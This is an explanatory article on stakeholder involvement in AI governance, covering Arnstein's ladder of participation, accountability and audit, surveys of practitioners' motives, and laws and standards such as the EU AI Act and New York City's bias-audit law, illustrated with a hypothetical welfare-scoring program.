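# Stakeholder involvement in AI governance, and the software that supports internal and external review of AI systems

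## What does it mean to involve stakeholders in overseeing an AI system?

Stakeholder involvement in AI governance means giving people other than a system's engineers a part in deciding whether to build it, how it should work, when it is fit for use, and when to withdraw it. AI governance is the wider set of rules, roles and procedures that organisations and states use to control AI systems. Stakeholders include a company's own lawyers and risk officers, its workers and customers, regulators, outside testers, and members of the public who may never have heard of the system. Much of the practice predates AI. American city planners were arguing about residents' say in urban renewal in the 1960s, and management scholars took up the word "stakeholder" in the 1980s. Specialised software now supports the work by storing the documents that reviewers read, recording who approved what, combining the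 opinions of large groups, or giving outside examiners controlled access to confidential systems.

The term "AI system" covers much more than chatbots. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), adopted by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition includes both large language models and programs that score loan applications.

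### Who counts as a stakeholder

The same text, which the OECD revised in 2024, defines stakeholders as all organisations and individuals that take part in AI systems or are affected by them, directly or indirectly. "AI actors", who have an active role in a system's life, are a subset. This broad definition has roots in management theory, where R. Edward Freeman introduced the term in 1984. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) sets out two definitions from that tradition. The wide one covers anyone who can affect an organisation's purpose or be affected by its pursuit of that purpose, while the narrow one covers only those whose support the organisation needs to exist. A benefits claimant singled out by a faulty program is a stakeholder under the wide definition but hardly one under the narrow definition, since the benefits office would carry on without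 his support. Work on AI has mostly followed the wide definition. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on collective control of AI, extends the word to all affected actors, including those with no economic interest.

Ajmani and colleagues ask whether, on the wide reading, everyone becomes a stakeholder once a system faces the general public. If so, the term does not help an organisation decide whom to consult. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a voluntary standard for companies, narrows the field to people and groups whose rights or interests a company's AI activities could harm, and their legitimate representatives. It asks companies to prioritise those most likely to be affected and to make special efforts to reach the most vulnerable. A workable definition of a stakeholder, then, is a person or organisation that has a right, claim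 or interest in an AI system, or whose life or work the system affects.

Stakeholders fall into three broad groups. Internal stakeholders, such as engineers, lawyers, managers, and risk and privacy staff, work for the organisation that builds or uses the system. External stakeholders with a commercial tie are chiefly the customers who buy the system and the users who operate it. External stakeholders without a commercial tie include regulators, auditors, workers, the wider public, and people who are affected by the system but never use it. These groups can overlap. The organisation may employ workers who have no more say than outsiders, and an auditor paid by the developer has a commercial tie to it.

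Some people in the outermost group affect AI without dealing with it directly. Ajmani and colleagues call them secondary stakeholders. Their examples include the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI's threat to their jobs and the moderators who closed more than 8,000 Reddit forums to the public in protest at Reddit's data deals with AI firms. Neither group had been invited to take part in decisions about AI. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* suggests that advocacy groups, civil society organisations or regulators with enough technical expertise may represent a population that is too large or scattered to speak for itself.

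A hypothetical example shows how these groups differ. A city's welfare office receives more applications than its staff can check by hand, and a software company offers it a program that scores each application and flags the highest scores for closer checking. The program does not reject anyone, but a flag means that a caseworker asks for more documents and the applicant waits longer for money. The software company is the developer, and the city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The city's lawyers, data-protection staff and managers are its internal stakeholders, but they are customers to the software company. The caseworkers are users, and the applicants are affected people who never use the program.

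### Points of entry in a system's life

The OECD divides the life of an AI system into phases: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building or adapting a model, testing, release, operation and monitoring, and retirement. The phases often repeat, and an organisation can decide to retire a system at any time while it is running. Involving people matters most at six points: the decision whether to build or buy, design, testing, approval, use and withdrawal.

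Before the city signs a contract, every option is open, including hiring more caseworkers or shortening the application form. Once the city has chosen software, discussion turns to its design, including which data the score uses, whether a postcode or an old debt may count, and what happens after a flag. During testing, testers may find that the model flags single parents far more often than other applicants. The office can still raise the threshold for a flag or send the model back, but sending it back now means delay and perhaps a dispute over the contract. At approval, the choices are yes, no, or yes with conditions. During use, the office can correct individual errors, adjust the threshold or switch the program off. Withdrawing the program stops new flags but doesn't settle what the city owes the people whose money it wrongly held up.

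People can therefore change less as an organisation commits money and signs contracts, even though they know more by then. At the outset nobody in the city can tell how often the program will be wrong. A year later the caseworkers know a good deal about that, but the office has reorganised its work around the flags. The OECD's 2026 guidance favours early involvement partly because outside views can then change a company's course before it has spent heavily. Its example is a healthcare developer that learns from clinicians and patient groups that they care more about being able to interpret a result than about a marginal gain in accuracy. A developer that learns this at the design point can choose a different kind of model, but by the approval point it would have reason to start again.

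Involving stakeholders only at the start has its own weakness, because AI systems keep changing after release. Marine Collins Ragnet, who studies participatory AI in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, argues in *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* (2026) that even highly participatory projects often dissolve at launch, after which control returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. The people who shaped the original design then have no part in decisions about new training data, model updates and new uses. If the invented city later applied the same scores to housing support, the applicants it had consulted about welfare would have had no say in that decision. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) likewise describes most participatory efforts as brief or limited to one phase. The OECD wants engagement to be continuous, but concedes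 that a very large company with hundreds of AI systems may be unable to engage people at several stages of each one, and that engagement on individual products may be practical only in certain high-risk settings.

The decision not to build an AI system is the hardest to study. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on AI systems that organisations abandoned or never developed, distinguishes feedback that an organisation asks for from resistance by outsiders. Either can end a project. The paper also notes that evidence about systems that were never completed is less likely to be published, so the literature probably understates how often stakeholders stop projects.

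### Degrees of influence

People who are involved at the right moment may still have little influence on the decision. The usual reference on this point is Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give residents over the outcome. Arnstein drew on her knowledge of US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, on which she had advised the government. She called the lowest two of the ladder's eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, non-participation, because officials use them to win people's support or correct their attitudes. She classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as "tokenism", and the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, as degrees of real citizen power.

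*Informing.* After signing the contract, the city posts a notice on its website describing in plain language the program and the data it uses. Applicants can now ask whether a flag explains their delay, but they have no channel for an answer and nothing left to influence. Arnstein considered information a possible first step towards real participation but noted that officials often provided it late and in one direction. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, Black residents pointed out that a plan put four small playgrounds in the white district and two in theirs. An official replied at length about costs per square foot, and the meeting endorsed the plan.

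*Consultation.* The city holds a hearing and sends out a survey before it signs. Applicants explain that a request for extra papers can cost them a day's wages. The city publishes a summary, then makes its own decision. Arnstein considered consultation alone a sham because nothing guaranteed that officials would take the views into account, but she also recorded a case in which it worked. Planners in Denver had assumed that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that these stores gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. How officials frame the question also matters. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds, but Arnstein pointed out that most of them had answered without knowing what else was on offer. A survey asking the invented city's applicants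 to choose between two versions of the program would repeat this mistake if it left out the option of more caseworkers.

*Sharing the decision.* The city and a claimants' association set up a joint board, and the city agrees not to buy or extend the program without the board's consent. This is partnership, in which neither side can change the ground rules alone. Arnstein's fullest example is Philadelphia, where officials called a meeting at short notice and asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages. The leaders protested, won a couple of weeks to review it, and returned with a replacement section that the city adopted word for word. Residents obtained five of eleven seats on the policy committee, a contract worth over $20,000 a month to pay for their own staff, and the power to hold back any plan until the parties had negotiated their differences. Federal law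 still gave the city council the final veto.

Placation, the rung between consultation and partnership on Arnstein's ladder, is easily mistaken for shared control. For example, two claimants sit on an advisory panel, but the city keeps the right to judge whether their advice is legitimate or feasible. The public description of such a panel may be identical to that of a joint board, so Ragnet wants official frameworks to separate consultative engagement, which gathers views to inform somebody else's decision, from governance authority, which is binding. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, similarly looks for signs that stakeholders' input changed a decision, not only that a consultation took place. Researchers who have placed AI projects on Arnstein's ladder find most of them on the lower rungs.

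The ladder has limits, several of which Arnstein stated herself. In reality there might be 150 rungs with blurred borders between them, and neither officials nor residents form a single bloc. The scheme also leaves out the obstacles on each side, from officials' racism and paternalism to the difficulty of organising a group that is answerable to its own neighbourhood. She took seriously the case against full community control, including its expense, the fragmentation of services and the chance that opportunists would capture it. She also summarised a government study which found that the residents who took part in one programme came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class, so their consent did not represent the views of the unemployed or the very poor. A claimants' association with a veto could be unrepresentative in the same way. The ladder measures power over a decision, but not whether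 the right people hold that power or use it well.

Ajmani and colleagues adapt the ladder to people far removed from decisions about an AI system, such as those whose writing ends up in training data. Their three rungs are informedness, consent and agency, and each depends on the one below. Agency means the capacity to shape the outcome. They cite research projects in which participants were informed and had consented but lacked agency because the researchers were trying to "fix" their opinions.

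### Accountability, review and audit

All these forms of involvement feed views into a decision, but they do not in themselves determine whether anyone must answer for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences include fines, bad publicity and a forum's veto over a decision. The forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen and many audit offices, for example, can expose mismanagement but usually cannot enforce a remedy, so they leave that to a parliament that can put pressure on the minister.

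Publishing information does not by itself meet this definition of accountability, because it does not oblige any particular body to examine what is published. Bovens also distinguishes participation from accountability, since participation supplies views in advance and lacks justification, judgement and consequences. The invented city's hearing is therefore an example of involvement. It would be accountability if a council committee summoned the welfare director a year later to explain why the program flags so many single parents, and could cut the budget if the answers were poor. The claimants' association may well speak at both.

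Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI. A forum questions a responsible party about the AI, judges what it has done and applies sanctions that can lead to changes in it. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. In practice, the responsible party is often hard to find. The software company can blame the city's data, the city can blame the model, and the caseworker can point to the flag. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes several ways to deal with it. A forum can treat the whole organisation as one actor, hold the person at the top responsible for everything below, or judge each official by what he or she contributed. It can also hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is fair only in special cases such as small collegiate bodies.

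A forum can find out what it needs to know through reviews and audits. A review is an examination of a system. It is internal when the reviewers work for the organisation that builds or uses the system and have the power to approve, change or stop it, and external when they do not work for that organisation. An audit is a review that checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports the result. The city's lawyers conduct a review when they read the contract and ask for changes. An accountant conducts an audit when they check whether the program's error rate stays below a limit written into the contract and report the figure.

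These activities may or may not produce accountability. An audit whose report nobody has to answer provides only information. By contrast, an internal review board that can block a launch, and to which the project team must justify itself, has the features of an accountability forum even before the system is in use. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, but allows that ministers may have to defend their positions to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate, and that officials adjust their plans because they expect to be judged later. Kun quotes a study of a video surveillance project in which an ethics board sent questions back to the developers between meetings, so accountability built up over time rather than in a single session.

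If the invented city has set up an internal review and consulted applicants without giving them a vote, the parties' positions would be roughly as follows.

| Party | Could know | Could say | Could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company's engineers | How the model works, its training data, test results | What the program cannot do | The model's design, within the contract |
| City lawyers, data-protection and risk staff | The contract, legal duties, the company's documents | Objections and conditions before signing | Whether the program passes review |
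| Welfare director and city council | Budget, staff reports, complaints | Public reasons for the choice | Whether to buy, continue or withdraw |
| Caseworkers | Which flags turn out to be wrong | Patterns in the errors | How to handle a flag, within office rules |
| Applicants and their association | What a delay costs, and which parts of their lives the form misses | Testimony, complaints, appeals | Nothing about the program itself |
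| Auditor | Whatever records and access the city grants | Whether the program met the criteria | The content of its report |
| Regulator or court | What the law lets it demand | A ruling with reasons | Whether to order a change or a halt, within its powers |

Suppose the program keeps flagging people whose pay varies from week to week. Applicants know why their pay varies. Caseworkers see that most of these flags turn up nothing wrong, and an auditor with access to the records could count how many. The engineers could change the score, though they may hear of the problem only if the city tells them. The council can insist on a correction or end the contract. If the applicants' association held a veto on a joint board, it could stop the city from extending the program until someone had done the count.

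## Why do organisations bring stakeholders in?

Consulting the invented city's applicants would take time and money, so someone at the software company or in the welfare office must first decide that it is worth doing. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the reasons that public bodies, researchers and campaigners give for involving people with the reasons AI practitioners report from their own work. They analysed 56 guidance documents, surveyed 130 practitioners and interviewed ten of them. The organisations that publish guidance mostly want affected people to have a say and developers to understand those people's circumstances, whereas the practitioners mostly wanted a product that customers would buy and use.

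### The reasons in published guidance

Kallina and colleagues studied guidance from 29 organisations, among them the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. They left out guidance written by companies because they wanted to compare outside expectations with commercial practice. They sorted the reasons for involving stakeholders into five benefits and counted the organisations that named each.

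Twenty-six of the 29 recommend involvement because it shares the power to decide. On this view, the people a system will affect should help decide what it is for and whether to build it. The Montreal Declaration, a set of principles the University of Montreal issued in 2018, states that citizens should be able to deliberate on the objectives of AI systems and the limits of their use. The worry behind this is that a small and fairly uniform group of people designs most systems and builds its own experience into them.

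The same number named a better understanding of the setting where a system will operate. Kallina and colleagues cite research on machine learning in hospitals, where most problems arose because the tools did not fit clinicians' needs or existing routines. Local knowledge also helps turn a general principle into a rule. In the invented city, "fairness" could mean that the score ignores postcodes, or that single parents wait no longer than anyone else, and applicants may care far more about one than the other. Twenty-two organisations named better foresight of risks, which depends on much the same knowledge. Amnesty International argues that marginalised communities are the most likely to suffer from new AI systems, and that companies should therefore seek out the groups that represent them.

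Sixteen organisations expected involvement to increase public understanding and trust. Fifteen named public scrutiny as a reason, meaning independent audits and a way for people to report harm once a system is running. Access Now, a digital-rights group, wants such reports to trigger investigations by enforcement bodies, which would bring reporting close to accountability in Bovens's sense.

These counts show how often organisations give a reason, but they are not evidence that involvement delivers the benefit. Kallina and colleagues assembled the 29 from earlier lists, their own knowledge and the advice of four experts, and had trouble finding English versions of government documents from other countries. The figures therefore describe prominent bodies rather than world opinion.

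### The reasons practitioners report

The survey asked practitioners to answer most questions about one system they had worked on, so that their answers would describe experience rather than intentions. The most common reasons for involving people were to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%), make the system easier to use (48%) and match customers' expectations (41%). Legal requirements were chosen by 28%, who ranked them second in importance among their reasons. Only 14% wanted to increase public trust and 11% to give agency to the people the system affects, and those who chose these reasons ranked them lowest. Nine of the ten interviewees described involvement as a way to meet a client's needs or find a product that would sell.

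Kallina and colleagues conclude that commercial interest is the main motive, but the survey answers alone do not quite establish this. The researchers class the wish to understand needs and concerns as a traditional commercial motive, because software firms have long studied users in order to serve them profitably. A developer could give the same answer because they care about the people affected.

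The figures on who took part are stronger evidence. Fifty-eight per cent of practitioners had involved typical end users, and 23% had involved outside experts in the system's field of application. Although 32% said that their system affected people who do not use it, only 11% had involved any of them. Similarly, 28% expected their system to affect the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. They found no significant difference and inferred that expected impact has no bearing on who takes part. For the general public, the data are too few to support that inference. Three of the 37 practitioners who expected their system to affect the public had involved it, compared with two of the other 93. With only five cases of involvement, the test could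 detect only a very large difference. It is safer to conclude that 34 of the 37 did not involve the public.

Involvement also came late. The most common methods were prototype trials (42%) and usability tests (41%), both of which need something to try out. Eight interviewees said their organisations involved outsiders mainly at this stage. None reported setting a system's objective with its users or other affected people. In nearly every account, managers at the company or its client set the objective, and only three interviewees had used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing. In the invented city, this approach would let applicants comment on the wording of a request for more papers but not on whether a program should score applicants.

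Developers (44%), senior executives (35%) and the internal legal team (35%) most often set the scope of involvement. Ethics staff took part in that decision in 14% of cases, and user researchers in 9%.

### Conflicts between commercial aims and stakeholders' views

Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management, whose only concern was the company's reputation. He summed up the attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

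Seven interviewees described a more personal conflict, in which findings contradicted what managers or colleagues already believed about the product. People had staked their careers on those beliefs and did not welcome a study that might refute them, especially early in a project, when it could still overturn the objective. The interviewee who had raised the risks also felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Nearly half said the main difficulty was persuading colleagues to act on what stakeholders had told them. In the wider survey, 23% named their company's attitude as a barrier to involving people.

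Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, had already reported similar tensions in commercial AI labs. They interviewed nine industry practitioners and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023. A practitioner at a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Each of these stories comes from one person, so together they show that such pressure occurs, but not how common it is.

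In the same interviews, Groves and colleagues found that most interviewees regarded public participation as a social good or an obligation, and some also thought it was good business. Those who used it to reduce bias often had to present it to colleagues as a source of revenue. An official commercial reason can therefore conceal a moral one, and a survey of companies' reasons for involving people may record the reason given to secure funding.

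Even organisations that want to involve stakeholders can struggle to do so. The interviewees described high costs, no team with clear responsibility, and colleagues who had never worked with community groups. Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, and one interviewee thought the methods might count as intellectual property. General-purpose AI, which has many possible uses, added another difficulty because participants struggle to judge a system without knowing where they will encounter it. One company brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but this produced little of use. Practitioners working on a specific product found it easier to get clear feedback.

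### How far the pattern holds

Kallina and colleagues used a convenience sample, meaning they recruited the participants they could reach. They found 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through their own networks and social media. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on related skills and screening questions about experience. Most respondents were men (82%) and lived in Europe (84%), and more than three-quarters had worked on AI for three years or less. The ten interviewees were respondents who had volunteered for further research.

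Kallina and colleagues suspect that the recruitment notices, which mentioned stakeholder involvement, attracted people who favour it, and that practice elsewhere is even weaker. The study could also understate involvement, since a junior developer may not know whom the policy or legal department has consulted. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations and chose many interviewees for their known interest in participation. Most of these people could still say little about what their own companies did, which makes it more likely that the companies did little.

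*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practice published up to August 2025. In research from before 2022, practitioners thought they should involve end users, but there was little sign that they did. Since 2023, more studies have described companies that involve users in testing, auditing and red-teaming (deliberately searching for a system's faults). Some companies also use customer complaints in formal audits, or ask clinicians and policy specialists to examine their work. Involvement is therefore less scarce than Groves and colleagues found, at least for users and experts.

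The review supports Kallina and colleagues on timing and influence. Users still take part mostly through intermediaries, such as user experience researchers, and usually after the company has settled the main features. Users help to find faults but seldom shape the design. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other development. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so the review is partly the industry's description of itself, and most of the underlying studies rely on what practitioners chose to tell interviewers.

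Ajmani and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from their own interviews. They argue that practitioners can make small improvements but cannot achieve genuinely participatory AI without large changes such as new regulation.

### Which benefits would a company pay for?

According to the argument from self-interest, involving people early costs less than meeting their objections late, and a well-informed company needs no other reason. *To Build or Not to Build?*, a study of 91 abandoned AI systems from a public repository of incidents, provides some support. Organisations dropped 77 of the systems after deployment, when they had already paid to build them. Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half of the 91 decisions, often through a backlash on social media, criticism from advocacy groups or press investigations. The paper suggests that managers would find the cost of early engagement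 more reasonable if they compared it with the cost of late resistance.

The threat may be weaker than those cases imply. The repository held 2,109 entries, so on the public record most controversies did not end in withdrawal. The researchers also collected 17 cases from practitioners, including five systems that practitioners thought their organisations should have dropped but had not. Development problems, such as poor data or weak performance, were a factor in 14 of the 17 cases, and stakeholder feedback in eight. The researchers did not test whether earlier consultation would have prevented any backlash. One practitioner who spoke to Groves and colleagues claimed that five years of critical headlines about the technology industry had affected neither share prices nor revenue. A company that shares this view has a reason to spend little on engagement.

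Legal risk appears to be a more dependable incentive. Kallina and colleagues compared 58 systems for regulated industries with 62 for unregulated ones. The legal or compliance team took part in 59% of the regulated projects and 29% of the others. External risk assessors took part in 17% and 2%. People affected by a system they do not use also took part more often in regulated projects (17% against 5%), but this gap is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The public was rarely involved in either group (3% and 5%). Firms in regulated industries may differ in other ways, such as size, so the comparison cannot prove that regulation caused these differences. It does suggest that companies respond to regulation mainly by bringing in people who can vouch for compliance.

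Companies have no similar incentive to share decisions. Suppose the invented city must choose between a hearing and a joint board on which the claimants' association holds a veto. A well-run hearing would already give the software company most of the useful information, such as which questions on the form confuse people. The veto would add a risk of losing the contract, so the company has no commercial reason to want the transfer of power that Arnstein valued. Exceptions arise when a company cannot proceed without people's cooperation, for instance when workers could refuse to use a tool. It may then offer them a real say in return.

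Kallina and colleagues used their own judgement, not measurements, to rate how far current practice could deliver each of the five benefits. Their ratings closely match how commercially advantageous each benefit is.

| Benefit | What a company may gain | What it has little commercial reason to seek | Kallina and colleagues' rating of current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared decision power | Cooperation it could not otherwise obtain | Participants' right to change or refuse the product | Very low |
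| Knowledge of context | A product that fits customers' work | The experience of people who neither buy nor use it | Medium, with limited scope |
| Foreseeing risks | Fewer failures, lawsuits and bad headlines | Warning of harms that cost the company nothing | Medium, with limited scope |
| Understanding and trust | Confidence among buyers | Understanding among people who will never be customers | Very low |
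| Public scrutiny | Evidence of compliance | Criticism that it cannot control | Low, with limited scope |

### Does the motive matter?

Involving stakeholders for commercial reasons can still do good. A patient benefits from a diagnostic tool whose maker consulted doctors, whether the motive was safety or sales. Deng and colleagues report that users who join in red-teaming find unusual failures that internal teams might overlook. Some of those failures would have hurt other people. A company that talks to its users regularly also gains staff and methods that it could later use with other groups. Employees who want wider involvement for its own sake can use the business case to get managers to listen. They can also use published guidance, and Kallina and colleagues cite research in which practitioners used it to win senior managers' support.

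Kallina and colleagues nonetheless argue that present practice works against fairness between groups. A company improves its system for the people it listens to, so the system becomes better and safer for them than for everyone else. In the invented city, thorough research into what the welfare office wants might give caseworkers a clearer screen and managers a faster way to flag doubtful claims, while applicants still waited for their money. Companies can also use consultation to deflect criticism. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues, with some bitterness, that coworkers would treat a conversation with a few Black people as proof that the company was being fair.

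The case for involving stakeholders depends largely on whether the people who pay for a system want the same things as the people it affects. A hospital and its patients both want a correct diagnosis, so a developer that satisfies the hospital's doctors will usually serve the patients too. A welfare office may want to catch more false claims while applicants want to be paid on time, so customer research is a poor substitute for asking the applicants. Developers cannot safely assume they know what affected people want. Deng and colleagues describe a survey in which the American public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did. Neither Kallina and colleagues nor Groves and colleagues measured whether any sort of involvement made a system less harmful, so the arguments on both sides rest more on reasoning about incentives than on results.

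Most of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulation to encourage participation. Two pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose process for medical devices requires patient involvement. But another expected companies to look for ways around any rule. Kallina and colleagues propose a compulsory impact assessment at the start of a project, in which the developer would report how it had agreed the system's objective with the communities the system will affect.

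## What do laws and standards require?

The compulsory impact assessment that Kallina and colleagues propose already has a partial counterpart in European law. By late 2026, legislators in the European Union and several American states had required some organisations to tell people about AI systems, record whom a system may harm, or hire an outside auditor. Hardly any of these duties give affected people a say in the decision. Voluntary standards recommend wider consultation, but organisations can legally ignore them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares AI policy in seven countries and the EU, and treats legal force separately from clarity. A statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules, while voluntary guidance can describe a practice in more detail but carry no penalty.

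### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Many of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include programs for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The invented city's welfare program would very probably be high-risk if the city were in Europe.

Article 26 requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers at the workplace. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating text would have required employers to consult the representatives to try to reach agreement, but the final Act requires only notice. The duty covers workers such as warehouse staff whose performance a program scores. It might not cover the city's caseworkers, who only read the flags. Welfare applicants would learn of the city's program through another clause of Article 26,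 which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a system, the deployer must record how it will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also record which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they may suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the national supervisory authority and update them when the facts change. Canada's federal departments complete a comparable questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

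The Act does not require deployers to consult any of the groups it lists. Recital 96, part of the explanatory preamble, states that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty. The Parliament's text would have required most deployers to notify interested bodies, involve representatives of affected people as far as possible, and allow six weeks for replies. The EU's older data protection law is slightly firmer. Organisations carrying out an assessment under it must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", though in practice the organisation first judges when that is.

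An employer that fails to notify its workers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The article that sets this fine does not list the impact assessment, so member states must set their own penalties for failing to do one. They also decide to what extent public bodies can be fined, so in some countries a welfare office could skip the assessment without being fined.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but Prabhakar and colleagues record that Regulation 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus package, revised the schedule for several of them. According to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

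Duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them and try to make them misbehave, but the Act lets them use their own staff. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, and a company that signs its safety chapter agrees to have independent external evaluators test such models. It need not do so if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* therefore describes outside evaluation as something the EU recommends but does not require.

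### Voluntary standards

The most widely cited American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It lists outcomes that an organisation should aim for, including a policy for collecting feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed a system and taking it into account, and a way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal the system's results. The framework also calls for regular assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build the system. It also recommends consulting affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation decides whether to do so.

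ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation. The organisation must identify its "interested parties", decide which of their expectations it will meet, and assess and document how its AI systems may affect individuals and society. An outside certification body can audit the organisation against these requirements and certify it. Certification shows that the organisation has a working process for handling risk, but it is not an assurance about any particular model. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments, including when to do them, who to involve and what to record. Neither standard is compulsory, though a customer can make certification a condition of a contract.

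Stakeholders can also influence the writing of a standard. NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a standard on testing AI, as part of a pilot project meant to widen participation beyond the usual committees. NIST invited comments by email and offered to attend meetings where organisations brought stakeholders together to speak. It planned to hand the draft to the committee that represents the United States in international standards bodies, after which NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor. The outline also supports involving resellers and customers in testing, because a model's developer rarely knows how they will use it.

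### State laws and the White House Accord

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so most binding rules come from states and cities, and several of these concern employment. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees when they use AI for hiring, promotion and similar decisions. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes draft rules under the law that would require employers to name the tool in job postings, notify current staff every year, and keep the notices for four years. The state postponed its hearing on the draft and had not set a new date by early June.

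From 1 October 2027, Connecticut's SB5 will also require employers to give applicants and employees written notice of a tool's trade name, its purpose, and the kinds and sources of personal data it uses. Employers will not have to audit the tool, but courts and officials hearing a discrimination claim may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, which gives employers some reason to test.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required employers and others to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess the risks of their systems. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Department of Justice joined on its side. A court suspended enforcement on 27 April, and on 14 May the governor signed a narrower law that replaced the original before it took effect (National Law Review, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026).

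Other state laws cover developers of the most capable models. Illinois SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, effective from 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws give officials and the public information but no role in the developer's decisions. In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the people who check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, to which anyone could report misconduct.

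Until the Illinois audits begin, outside evaluation of these models depends on the companies' consent. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. Their companies promise to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external "auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The companies can choose either, and an evaluator, unlike an auditor, may work without fixed criteria. The Accord is voluntary, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, argues that only legal mandates would correct the balance of power between companies and their evaluators.

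A future federal law could remove some of the state duties. *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), a survey by the law firm Sheppard, describes a draft bill made public in June 2026 that would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The bar would likely cover the Illinois audits and the RAISE Act. Rules on how employers use AI look safer because they don't regulate development.

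### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City has required outside review of commercial AI for longer than any other jurisdiction. Under Local Law 144, passed in late 2021 and enforced since July 2023, employers and employment agencies may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates, at least ten business days beforehand, that they will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

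The auditor's main task is to calculate "impact ratios". For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor divides the number selected from each group by the number who applied, then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool passes 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the women's ratio is 0.75. The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing convention in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, under the city's guidance, an employer need not act on the result.

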